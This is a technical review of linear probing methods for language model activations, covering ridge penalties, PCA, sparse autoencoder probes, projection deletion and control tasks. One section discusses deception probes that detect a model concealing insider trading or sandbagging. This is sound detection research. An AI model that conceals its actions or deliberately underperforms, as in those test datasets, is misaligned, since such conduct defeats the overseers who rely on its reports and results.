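Papers often present the two ends of this range as different methods. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts a difference-of-means direction, which depends only on the two class averages, with a logistic regression direction, which is fitted to classify all the examples. With a strong enough penalty, the two directions are the same. The linear support vector machine, a third common method, finds the maximum-margin direction when it allows no training errors. If two of these probes disagree, the first thing to compare is their regularisation strength.

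Squared error in place of the logistic loss gives an even simpler formula. Along the j-th principal direction, the weight is proportional to

θⱼ / (vⱼ + λ),

where θⱼ is the difference of means along that direction and vⱼ the variance within each class. With λ = 0, this is Marks and Tegmark's covariance-corrected probe, and with a very large λ it is the plain difference of means. A small λ magnifies differences along directions with little variance. For the same difference in means, a direction with variance 0.01 gets 100 times the weight of one with variance 1 if λ = 0, but only about twice the weight if λ = 1. This helps if the small variance is real and hurts if it only looks small because there were few examples.

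The best penalty therefore depends on the data. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture* that, for two Gaussian clusters, regularisation can in some cases reach the best possible accuracy. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) found that the best penalty for squared error is infinite at every ratio n/d if the clusters are equally large and the noise is the same in every direction. This agrees with the earlier result that averaging is optimal in that case. For clusters of unequal size, the best penalty is finite. Real activations vary unevenly across directions, which is a second reason to expect the best penalty to be finite.

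### Settings that change the penalty

Many probes use logistic regression from the Python library scikit-learn, whose documentation gives the default C = 1 mentioned earlier. The penalty λ = 1/(Cn) depends on n because scikit-learn adds the losses of all examples without averaging them.

At the default setting, λ is 0.01 for 100 examples and 0.0001 for 10,000. If C is fixed along a learning curve, the penalty therefore weakens as the sample grows. Livezey (2019) pointed out in *Difference in normalization between Lasso and LogisticRegression + L1*, a message to the library's mailing list, that the library's lasso averages the error and does not behave this way. Repeated data has the same effect as a larger C. If a researcher counts 50 tokens from each text as separate examples, the penalty per example falls by a factor of 50, though the number of independent texts stays the same.

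A penalty that fades as data accumulate can be reasonable, because in Bayesian terms C is the variance of a Gaussian prior on each weight, and more data should outweigh a prior. But C = 1 is a very loose prior for wide activations. With 4,096 standardised dimensions, weights drawn from this prior would give scores with a typical size of √4,096 = 64, whereas a score of 5 means a probability above 99 per cent. For a typical score of about 2, C would need to be ≈ 0.001.

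The scale of the activations also changes the effective penalty. Multiplying all activations by 10 lets the probe use weights a tenth as large, which has the same effect as dividing λ by 100. Without standardisation, the same value of C can therefore regularise one layer much more strongly than another. Standardisation prevents this but changes the direction the probe approaches as the penalty grows. If δⱼ is the difference between the class means in dimension j and sⱼ is that dimension's standard deviation, the direction's components in the original coordinates become proportional to δⱼ/sⱼ² instead of δⱼ. A heavily penalised probe on standardised activations therefore gives more weight to dimensions that vary little than the raw difference of means does.

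*World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports these settings well. It predicts places and dates with ridge regression, fits the standardisation on training data only, and chooses the penalty by cross-validation within the training set. It also states the range of penalties it searched, which for language model activations was 29 values from 0.01 to 100,000. Stating the range is useful because a best value at either end would suggest that a better one lies outside it.

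### Early stopping and weight decay

The number of training steps can regularise a probe even if the paper mentions no penalty. If gradient descent starts at w = 0, every example has pᵢ = 1/2, so the first step is in the difference-of-means direction when the classes are the same size. If the data are separable, w approaches the maximum-margin direction after many steps. The number of steps therefore affects the direction in much the same way as the strength of a penalty.

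Wu and colleagues showed that gradient descent with step size η resembles ridge regularisation with λ = 1/(ηt) after t steps, provided that the step size is small enough. For example, 1,000 steps of size 0.01 correspond to λ = 0.1. The two weight vectors are never more than 45° apart, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. These bounds are loose, so a paper that compares directions should not treat the two methods as interchangeable. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that the two methods converge to the same direction for many losses, though this requires stopping fairly late.

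Weight decay shrinks all the weights by a small fraction at every step. In plain gradient descent, this is identical to a ridge penalty, because the gradient of (λ/2)‖w‖² is λw. The two can differ with Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight. Reproducing a direction therefore requires the optimiser, step size, number of steps and weight decay as well as λ.

### How much tuning the penalty helps

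The largest test of these effects on language models is Gao and colleagues' benchmark of RAPTOR, a ridge logistic regression probe with a penalty tuned separately for each model, dataset and layer. The six models are Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B and 32B), Gemma (7B) and Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B). The six datasets cover sentiment in film reviews, statements about cities, common claims, altered facts, hate speech and sarcastic headlines.

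For each layer, the procedure standardises the activations and tries 100 penalties, from λ = 10,000/n down to 0.01/n (C from 0.0001 to 100). It keeps the penalty with the highest validation accuracy, or the stronger one if two are tied. It then refits the probe on the training and validation data together, lowering λ to keep C the same for the larger sample. Gao and colleagues repeated this for five random splits.

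They also measured how stable each direction was. For three of the models, they refitted every probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random 20 per cent of the data, and averaged the absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of directions. The table gives the median over 18 combinations of model and dataset.

| Probe | Accuracy, average over layers | Accuracy, best layer | Direction stability |
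|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR (tuned penalty) | 81.9% | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Fixed penalty, C = 1 | 78.3% | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 74.7% | 82.7% | 0.99 |
| GCS (distribution over directions) | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0.95 |
| xRFM (nonlinear) | 81.9% | 86.4% | 0.70 |

Tuning the penalty raised layer-average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over the default. The gain was only 0.8 points for statements about cities, where even the default probe was at least about 99 per cent accurate at the best layer. It was 4.8 points for altered facts, 5.4 for hate speech and 6.0 for common claims. The penalty therefore matters most on difficult tasks, where a few points are most likely to change a paper's conclusion. A tuned linear probe also did as well as xRFM, so when a nonlinear method beats an untuned logistic regression, the weak penalty may be the reason.

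At the best layer, the probe with the default penalty and the difference-of-means probe fell short of the tuned probe by similar amounts. One would expect this if the default penalty regularises too little and the difference of means too much. This explanation is only approximate, because the difference-of-means probe used raw activations and the other two used standardised ones.

The tuned probe's direction was more stable than the fixed-penalty one in 15 of the 18 combinations. But all the stability figures are higher than they would be for probes trained on separate datasets, because any two refits shared about 80 per cent of their examples. If a probe were a simple average of its examples, this overlap would give the errors of two refits a correlation of 0.8. A measured similarity of 0.90 would then correspond to about 0.5 for separate datasets of the same size, and 0.81 to about 0.05.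 These conversions are rough because logistic regression is not a simple average, but they show that probes trained on separate datasets may be much less similar than the measured figures suggest.

The similarity also depends on the coordinates used. Gao and colleagues compared xRFM's directions in standardised coordinates and all the others in the original ones, so xRFM's similarity of 0.70 is not strictly comparable with the rest.

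### What the theory predicts about accuracy and direction

Gao and colleagues analyse a simplified model to explain these results. The activations are Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, and one true direction determines the probability of each label through a logistic function. They split the fitted weight vector into the signal the probe has found, which lies along the true direction and has length α, and noise, which lies at right angles to it and has length σ.

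As n and d grow with a fixed ratio between them, α and σ settle at values that depend on only three quantities: n/d, the penalty λ, and the strength of the signal, κ. Three equations determine these values, though they need a numerical solution. The held-out accuracy is then

accuracy = E[ g(κZ) Φ(αZ/σ) + g(−κZ) (1 − Φ(αZ/σ)) ],

where Z is a standard normal variable, g is the logistic function and Φ is as before. For a given Z, g(κZ) is the chance that the label is positive and Φ(αZ/σ) the chance that the probe predicts positive. The probe enters the formula only through α/σ. At α/σ = 0 the accuracy is one half, and as α/σ grows it approaches the highest value that the noisy labels allow. Shrinking all the weights equally does nothing to accuracy, so the penalty helps only if it reduces the noise by a larger proportion than the signal.

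The same two lengths determine the direction. The cosine between a fitted probe and the true direction is α/√(α² + σ²). If two probes come from separate samples, their noise parts are nearly at right angles to each other, and the cosine between the probes is about

α² / (α² + σ²).

The difference-of-means example from the previous section shows that estimating a direction reliably can take several times more data than training an accurate classifier. With ‖μ‖ = 2, 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 examples, α² = 4 and σ² = d/n ≈ 4.1, and the probe is 92 per cent accurate. A second probe, trained on another 1,000 examples, is equally accurate, but the cosine between the two is 4/8.1 ≈ 0.49, an angle of about 60°. Each is about 45° from the true direction. Raising the cosine to 0.9 would take about 9,200 examples per probe and would increase accuracy by only five points, to 97 per cent.

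In the test on real activations described in the previous section, Gao and colleagues measured how closely each probe's scores followed those of a separate reference classifier, and put the resulting signal and noise into the accuracy formula. They did not use the three equations to predict α and σ. The rank correlations, which ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, therefore support the link between α/σ and accuracy, but are weaker evidence that n/d and λ determine α/σ as the theory says.

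On real activations, the difference-of-means probe was the most stable and the least accurate. The theory predicts that the most stable probe should be the most accurate, because a larger α/σ improves both stability and accuracy. The likely reason for the mismatch is that real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the difference of means does not correct for this. Its error is then mostly the same tilt in every refit, so the refits can agree closely with each other and still be wrong. The formula for the cosine does not account for this because it assumes independent noise.

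The best penalty also depends on the shape of the data distribution. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* finds that for two equal clusters with heavy tails, the best penalty grows without limit only as the tails approach Gaussian. Gao and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that similar laws hold for many non-Gaussian distributions, but they use their own theory to explain trends and still choose λ by validation.

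### Claims to have found "the" direction

The theory assumes that a single true direction exists, so results that match it cannot show that a language model represents a concept as a single direction. High accuracy cannot show this either, because the two probes were both accurate despite being 60° apart. A paper that reports "the truth direction" or "the deception direction" has found one direction for a particular dataset, penalty, scaling and optimiser.

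Conversely, two probes with a low cosine may still detect the same thing. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so 0.49 is very far from chance. In the example, the two probes differ only in their estimation errors, and averaging them would raise accuracy from 92 to about 95 per cent. Researchers could estimate how much of a disagreement such errors can explain by training two probes on separate halves of the data and reporting their cosine. They could repeat the comparison for several penalties to see how much depends on λ. Neither check detects errors common to both halves, such as those due to the wording of the prompts. Changing the wording altered Noël's directions far more than splitting the data did.

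Steering is a more direct test of a direction, but only if researchers measure the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues added RAPTOR's directions to the activations with just enough strength to bring the probe's own probability to 0.9999 or 0.0001. This succeeded in every case, which was guaranteed because a simple formula gives the strength needed to reach any probe score. To measure the effect on generated text, they steered responses to neutral film prompts towards a chosen sentiment and had a language model rate the strength of that sentiment from 1 to 10. On the 160 of 300 cases that were valid for every method, the average rating was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with GCS and 2.88 with RAPTOR. RAPTOR's direction did influence the text, but sentiment changed only weakly even though steering moved the probe's probability close to 0 or 1.

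## What reducing the dimensions before probing does

A ridge penalty shrinks a probe's weights but keeps all d dimensions. Many researchers use PCA to reduce each activation to between 10 and 100 numbers before fitting the probe. This can make the probe more accurate when labelled examples are scarce. It can also discard the property they are looking for, because PCA keeps the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not these are related to the label.

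### From d dimensions to m

PCA subtracts the mean activation x̄ from every example, usually after standardisation. It then finds the direction u₁ along which the examples vary most, the direction u₂ at right angles to u₁ with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. The researcher keeps the first m directions and replaces each activation x with the m coordinates zⱼ = uⱼ·(x − x̄).

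A probe fitted on these coordinates has m weights, a₁ to aₘ. It is still a linear probe on the full activation, except that PCA limits its direction to the form w = a₁u₁ + … + aₘuₘ.

Reducing the dimensions with PCA before probing is a hard form of regularisation. With squared error, a ridge penalty multiplies the unpenalised weight along the j-th principal direction by vⱼ/(vⱼ + λ), where vⱼ is the variance along that direction. For λ = 0.1, this factor is 0.91 if the variance is 1 and 0.09 if it is 0.01. PCA replaces this gradual decline with a factor of 1 for the first m directions and 0 for the rest.

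Reducing the dimensions makes training accuracy informative again. With 1,000 examples and 100 components instead of 4,096 dimensions, there are ten examples per dimension, and a linear probe can almost never separate random labels. If a probe makes no training errors on these components, that is evidence that the components are related to the labels.

Even when a property is easy to read, PCA may discard it because it varies too little. Suppose that a property shifts activations by plus or minus 0.2 along some direction, and that the remaining variation along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.1. Someone who knew the direction could classify 97.7 per cent of examples correctly. But the total variance along it is only 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. If 100 unrelated directions vary more than that, a probe on the first 100 components will do no better than guessing.

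Real activations can show a milder form of this. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied questions that a small Qwen model either refused or answered wrongly. The difference between the two class means lay almost entirely in the plane of the first two components. Those two components alone gave 86.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.2 per cent for always guessing the larger class. But the direction of a logistic regression probe was 63° from the difference of means and lay partly outside that plane, so the lower-variance components also helped to classify individual answers.

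### Which examples should determine the components

PCA does not use labels, so researchers can fit it on any activations they have. Collecting more unlabelled activations only requires running the model on more text, and a large number of them makes the estimated components precise. The text needs to resemble the labelled examples, or its main directions of variation may differ from theirs. Fitting PCA on the labelled training set avoids this mismatch, but n examples yield at most n − 1 components, and the last of these are very imprecise.

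Fitting PCA on the training and test examples together is a mistake. The components then partly reflect the test inputs, so test accuracy no longer measures how well the whole procedure would do on new inputs. The harm is usually small because PCA doesn't use the test labels. If the labels were random, test accuracy would still average 50 per cent. Kazei avoids the problem by fitting the standardisation and the PCA on the training fold only.

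Using the labels to select features before splitting the data is much worse. Suppose a researcher has 100 examples with random labels and 4,096 independent dimensions of pure noise. The researcher keeps the 20 dimensions whose averages differ most between the classes, and then sets aside 20 examples for testing. Each chosen dimension differs between the classes by about three standard errors in the full dataset, and the difference carries over to the test examples because the researcher used them to choose the dimensions. A difference-of-means probe on these 20 dimensions would classify about 90 per cent of the test examples correctly, even though its true accuracy is 50 per cent.

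Repeating the split would not expose the error, because every random split of the same 100 examples gives a similar result. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, make the general point that an estimate can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. They recommend carrying out every step that learns from data, including normalisation and feature selection, on the training portion alone.

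### How many examples PCA needs to find a direction

The components are themselves estimates, and in high dimensions they can be poor ones. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the simplest case. The activations are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is τ. If PCA uses n activations with d dimensions, the squared cosine between the first component and the true direction is, for large n and d,

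c² = (1 − γ/(τ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(τ − 1)), where γ = d/n,

as long as γ is less than (τ − 1)². Otherwise it is zero, because chance variation among so few examples hides the true direction completely.

If d = 4,096 and a direction has 11 times the background variance, then τ − 1 = 10. With 100 activations, γ is 40.96 and c² = 0.590/5.096 ≈ 0.116, so the cosine is about 0.34 and the first component is 70° away from the true direction. With 1,000 activations, the cosine is 0.82 and the angle is 34°. With 40 or fewer, the first component is no closer to the true direction than a random direction would be.

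These numbers matter for a popular way of finding concept directions, which *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) helped to establish. The researcher runs the model on contrast pairs, subtracts one activation from the other in each pair, and takes the first principal component of the differences as the direction for a concept such as honesty. Each pair therefore counts as one example.

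If every difference is positive minus negative, subtracting their mean before PCA removes the concept. One way to prevent this is to flip the signs of a random half of the differences. If the noise in the differences has variance 1 in every direction and the average difference before flipping has length δ, the variance along the concept direction becomes τ = 1 + δ², and the formula applies.

Averaging the unflipped differences instead gives the difference-of-means direction. Its squared cosine with the true direction is 1/(1 + γ/(τ − 1)). The squared cosine for PCA is this value multiplied by (1 − γ/(τ − 1)²), so PCA is always less accurate in this model. The table gives both cosines for d = 4,096 and τ = 11.

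| Contrast pairs | First component of differences | Average of differences |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

PCA ignores which text in each pair is the positive one, and that information helps when there are few pairs. Averaging's advantage over PCA is larger for weaker concepts. If the variance along the concept direction is only three times the background variance, averaging 1,000 pairs gives a cosine of 0.57 with that direction, while PCA gives about zero.

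Real activations have more noise in some directions than in others. If most of the noise lies along a few hundred directions, PCA may need fewer pairs than the formula predicts. But the activations may also vary more along one of those directions than along the concept direction. For example, if the honest text is much longer in some pairs and much shorter in others, the first component may capture length, which averaging over the pairs would cancel out.

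### How many components to keep

Njaradi and colleagues developed their formula to find the best number of components. In their model, PCA finds the components from one set of unlabelled activations, and least squares then predicts a numerical outcome from the first m coordinates of a separate labelled set. When the outcome depends on the leading direction, the best m falls into three regimes.

With few unlabelled and few labelled examples, keeping all the dimensions works best, because PCA cannot locate the leading direction and would discard much of the signal. With many unlabelled examples and few labelled ones, keeping very few components works best, sometimes only the first. With many labelled examples, compression is of little use because the regression can estimate the weights well without it. Probing usually falls into the second case, since text is plentiful but labels are scarce.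 In a broad part of the simulated range, adding an unlabelled example reduced the error more than adding a labelled one.

The boundaries of these regimes depend on the task. Noisier outcomes favour fewer components. Compression helps in fewer cases if the outcome depends mostly on directions that it discards. A ridge penalty shrinks the range in which compression helps, because it already provides some of the same protection against overfitting. Without a penalty, keeping about as many components as there are labelled examples is the worst choice, because it puts the regression at its interpolation threshold. With 100 examples, 100 components can be much worse than 10 or all 4,096.

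Njaradi and colleagues tested these predictions on language models by training probes for the sentiment of film reviews on the last layer of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model with 512 dimensions. They used ten checkpoints from the model's training, between 100 and 67,349 labelled reviews, and 14 values of m from 2 to 512. They computed the components from up to 102,400 passages of the model's training text. With 2,000 labelled reviews, an intermediate number of components worked best, and the best number was smaller for later checkpoints. With the full dataset, accuracy kept rising as m increased to 512.

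With only about 100 labelled reviews, the best number of components was high again, so strong compression may not help at this sample size. Njaradi and colleagues suggest that this is because the main directions of variation in ordinary text are only weakly related to sentiment. That is plausible, but the best number also varied more between runs at the smallest sample sizes, so this result is less certain than the others.

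The link to the theory is looser than the similar pattern suggests. Njaradi and colleagues treat the number of training steps as a stand-in for the number of unlabelled examples. But PCA used the same 102,400 passages, or 200 per dimension, at seven of the ten checkpoints, so the components were precisely estimated at all seven. The model changed between these checkpoints, but the amount of data for PCA did not. The reported benefit of PCA should also be discounted somewhat, because they chose m by accuracy on 872 validation sentences and reported accuracy on the same sentences. Since the choices included all 512 dimensions, the best m could not have scored lower than the full-width probe.

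Their test of label noise is more convincing. Across nine language tasks, they replaced the labels of up to 80 per cent of the training examples with random ones. When they fitted the components on the labelled data, the average best number of components fell from 185 to 99 in the 70-million-parameter model and from 321 to 147 in a 410-million-parameter model with 1,024 dimensions. The best number rose only on the smallest dataset, which had 634 training examples.

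In several other studies, changing the number of components or leaving out PCA made little difference. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, 2026) used PCA to reduce each layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 4,096 dimensions to 100, and their ridge-penalised probes did almost as well without it. Kazei used 16 components and got similar results with 4 to 64. Yao, Anand and colleagues (*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, 2026) used 64 components and found similar trends for difference-of-means probes without PCA.

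PCA keeps a property that is one of the main sources of variation in the dataset, which probably explains two of these cases. Human-written and machine-generated text form visibly separate groups on the first two components from the sixth layer onwards, and Kazei's refusals also stand apart without any use of labels.

The number of components mattered in *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which studied how models represent positions in a tree while finding a path through it. Linear probes predicted the depth of each node and the distance between pairs of nodes from the first 10 components. These captured about 90 per cent of the variance in most layers, yet the probes improved when Dawes and colleagues kept more components. Retaining 90 per cent of the variance therefore does not guarantee retaining 90 per cent of the relevant information. A better check is to run the probe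 with several values of m, the number of components, and once without PCA under a tuned penalty.

### Choosing components that transfer

PCA ranks components by variance, but a researcher can keep any subset of them. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, an ICML workshop paper, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether the right subset would make deception probes work on new kinds of data. They trained logistic regression on 59 honest and 172 deceptive replies from role-playing scenarios, using one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and tested the probe on three other datasets. In the first, a model playing a stock trader reports on its trades and may conceal that it used inside information. In the second, it has already concealed this and must confirm or deny it. The third contains sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a task.

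The probe trained on all dimensions reached an AUROC of 0.706 on the trading reports, 0.874 on the confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored between 0.87 and 0.95 using only the first 100 components of the role-playing data, so those components contained more information than the earlier figures show. The probe trained on role-playing had found a direction that did not transfer to the test datasets.

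Yoo and Skapars then built subsets one component at a time, adding whichever component most improved AUROC on the new dataset. The probe's weights still came from the role-playing data. With 8 to 15 components on average, AUROC rose to 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. Choosing the same number of components by variance gave a far lower AUROC on both.

The improvement depended on labelled examples from the new dataset, which Yoo and Skapars used to choose the components but not to train the weights. They scored the probes on separate examples, but still describe the result as an upper bound on transfer. Someone who wants to detect an unfamiliar kind of deception has no such labels. The result shows that a good subset of components exists, but not that a researcher could find it without those labels.

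The second method needs no labels from the new data. A language model read the role-playing examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Using the 19 components that were twice rated 6, the highest rating given, raised AUROC to 0.881 on the trading reports, which closed 78 per cent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the upper bound. On sandbagging, AUROC rose only to 0.662, closing 25 per cent of the gap. The method of selection made little difference on confirmations because they were already easy.

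The published lists of components suggest that no single subset works for deception in general. Only five components appear in the lists for more than one test dataset, and about four would do so if lists of the same lengths were drawn at random from 100 components. Many of the chosen components also rank low in variance, including ten of the 13 for the trading reports. PCA on 231 examples cannot estimate such components precisely, because it cannot reliably separate directions with nearly equal variance. A new sample of role-playing dialogues would probably yield different components, with different descriptions. It would be worth repeating the experiment on several samples, and with a tuned ridge penalty instead of a fixed one.

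### Learned sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is another way to use unlabelled activations. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, chosen from a set that often has more than 100,000. Many of these directions, called latents, seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. If one of them matches the property of interest, a probe should need very few labelled examples, because it has only a few weights to fit.

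Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using their 113 datasets and 20 training set sizes, the smallest being two examples. They used autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, and kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the classes. They chose these latents using only the training examples, which avoids the leak described above. They then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero.

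Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse probes with ordinary methods in a way that was unusually fair to the ordinary methods. They tuned each of five, including ridge logistic regression and unpenalised regression on principal components, over ten hyperparameter settings. For every dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its AUROC on the test set, once with sparse probes included and once without. If a sparse probe was picked because it did well on the validation data by luck, its weaker test score would therefore count against sparse probing.

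Adding the sparse probes did not improve average performance at any sample size. With the largest training sets, validation selected a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Sparse probes also did no better on average when one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight datasets with altered test examples, such as text translated into another language, they often did worse than logistic regression.

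One possible reason is that choosing 16 latents out of 131,000 requires labelled data. With 20 examples, many irrelevant latents will differ between the classes by chance, so counting only the weights understates how much the procedure has to learn. The tuned alternatives were also strong. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first reported encouraging results in an online post, then revised it to say that the results were "now substantially more negative". For example, sparse probes that combined information from several tokens had seemed promising, but they lost most of their advantage when compared with a logistic regression probe that learned which tokens to attend to.

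### Whether deleting a direction deletes the information

PCA deletes directions along which the activations vary little. Researchers also delete directions to find out whether a model uses what a probe has found. They project the probe's direction ŵ out of the activation h, replacing h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, and let the model continue. If its performance hardly changes, they may conclude that the model did not need the information. *Refit the Probe* trained a new probe on the altered activations to test whether the information was gone.

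A probe refitted after the deletion was almost always about as accurate as the original. The main experiments used small four-layer models with 128 dimensions, trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, combining permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. In one model, the probe's accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. In another, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Across 15 combinations of task and architecture, with four training runs each, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 cases.

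The paper explains this with a two-number activation, h = (y, y), where both numbers equal the label y. A probe may use only the first number, and deleting that one leaves the second intact. Projecting out the diagonal (1, 1), along which the class means differ, is more efficient because it leaves (0, 0) whatever the label. In general, for a label with two values, projecting out the exact difference between the class means makes the means equal, so no linear probe can then achieve a lower logistic loss than one that ignores the activation.

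Logistic regression usually finds a direction other than the difference between the means, so deleting that direction leaves part of the difference in place. *Refit the Probe* repeatedly deleted the probe's direction and refitted the probe until it fell to chance or 100 directions had been deleted. This removed between 66 and 100 of the 128 directions on average, and in many cases the probe was still above chance at the end. Such counts partly measure how inefficient the deletion method is. The same may be true of the 20 to 100 usable directions for deception that Boxo and colleagues found with a similar procedure.

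The count means even less when data are scarce. In the Gaussian example with ‖μ‖ = 2, 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 training examples, a single direction contains all the information. The estimated difference of means is about 45° from that direction, so deleting the estimated direction removes only half of the squared signal. A new probe trained on another 1,000 examples would still be 79 per cent accurate, compared with 92 per cent before the deletion. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence of a second direction. The squared signal that remains is always less than d/n, so the problem disappears when there are many examples per dimension.

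Deleting the larger set of directions changed the conclusion about what the models use. For the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, deleting one direction had reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9 per cent. Deleting the whole set removed between 78 and 98 per cent of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations, while deleting equally many random directions removed at most 4 per cent. The bracket task is harder to interpret because deleting random directions also reduced performance substantially.

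*Refit the Probe* also warns that the original activations may hardly vary along a probe's direction. This can happen when the researcher fits the probe on standardised dimensions and converts its weights back, which magnifies the weights of dimensions with little variation. Deleting such a direction barely changes the activation, so the model's performance would stay the same whether or not the model uses the information. This may partly explain another result in *H-Probes*. As Dawes and colleagues kept more components, the probes became more accurate, but deleting the probes' directions damaged the model less. Dawes and colleagues conclude that the additional directions matter less to the model. But the additional components also have less variance, so deleting them changes the activations less. Comparing the effect of each deletion with the effect of deleting a random direction of equal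 variance, as *Refit the Probe* does, would help to separate the two explanations.

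## Control tasks, selectivity and the capacity of the probe

A control task gives the inputs of a probing task random labels that a probe can learn only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, memorising could account for much of the accuracy on the real task. The comparison works only when something in the inputs, such as a word, occurs in both the training and the test data. Some recent papers report selectivity from data where nothing recurs, so their figures are just accuracy minus chance.

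### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019) observed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve their input. High accuracy may therefore come from what the probe learned from its labels rather than from what the model represents. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with 1,024 dimensions per layer. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun". The training set had 39,832 sentences of newspaper text, close to a million words.

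For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. They drew the tags in about the same proportions as in the real task. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word from its activation and remember its tag.

The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer. Dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs or units during training, was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time. The rank-10 linear probe compresses each activation to 10 numbers before predicting a tag.

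| Probe | Restraint | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | none (1,000 units) | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | none (1,000 units each) | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
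| Two hidden layers | dropout | 97.4% | 94.1% | 3.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units each | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

All nine probes tag about 97 per cent of words correctly, but their accuracy on random tags ranges from 64 to 94 per cent. Without constraints, the neural networks beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task, and memorising could easily explain such a small gain.

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 was the most effective way to constrain the networks, and it barely reduced tagging accuracy. But the number of weights does not fully measure capacity. The rank-10 linear probe and the network with one layer of 10 units both have about 10,700 weights and differ only in the network's nonlinear step, yet the network scored 16.6 points higher on random tags.

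Weight decay and smaller training sets also raised selectivity at suitable settings, but dropout and early stopping did little to raise it for the tagging networks. Choosing a regulariser by held-out accuracy does not ensure high selectivity, because a probe that has memorised each word's tag also does well on new sentences, where most of the words appeared in the training data.

Hewitt and Liang found some direct signs that what the flexible probes learned was itself affecting the results. They compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten neural network probes. The network probes were better at telling nouns from adjectives, but they often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the networks detect "name" and "plural ending" separately and combine them, which the linear probes are less able to do.

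Selectivity can mislead when one of the two tasks it compares is much easier than the other. Hewitt and Liang also probed for dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. For the control task, they chose at random whether to link every occurrence of a given word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real edges and 93.0 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of −0.7. The random rule has only three possible outcomes for each word and is much simpler than English grammar, so this result does not mean that ELMo lacks syntax.

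Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe's tagging accuracy was 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags. Consistent with this explanation, the probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags but a selectivity of only 20.6 when applied to an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors.

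*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied the same design to 25 models and six languages, and again found linear probes more selective than neural network probes. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. It was close to zero for the lexeme, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share, although accuracy was high in early layers. Li and Subramani infer that surface correlations explain most of the lexeme accuracy. But a word's spelling nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real task can also be done by recognising a word and recalling its label. Selectivity for the lexeme would therefore probably be near zero in any model that preserves word identity.

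### Why the items must recur

Suppose that a share r of the test items also occurred in training, that the probe remembers the label of such an item with probability m, and that a guess is right with probability c. The accuracy on the control task is then

c + rm(1 − c).

With two equally common labels, r = 0.9 and m = 0.8, the accuracy is 86 per cent. If no item recurs, r is zero and the accuracy is 50 per cent, however much the probe has memorised.

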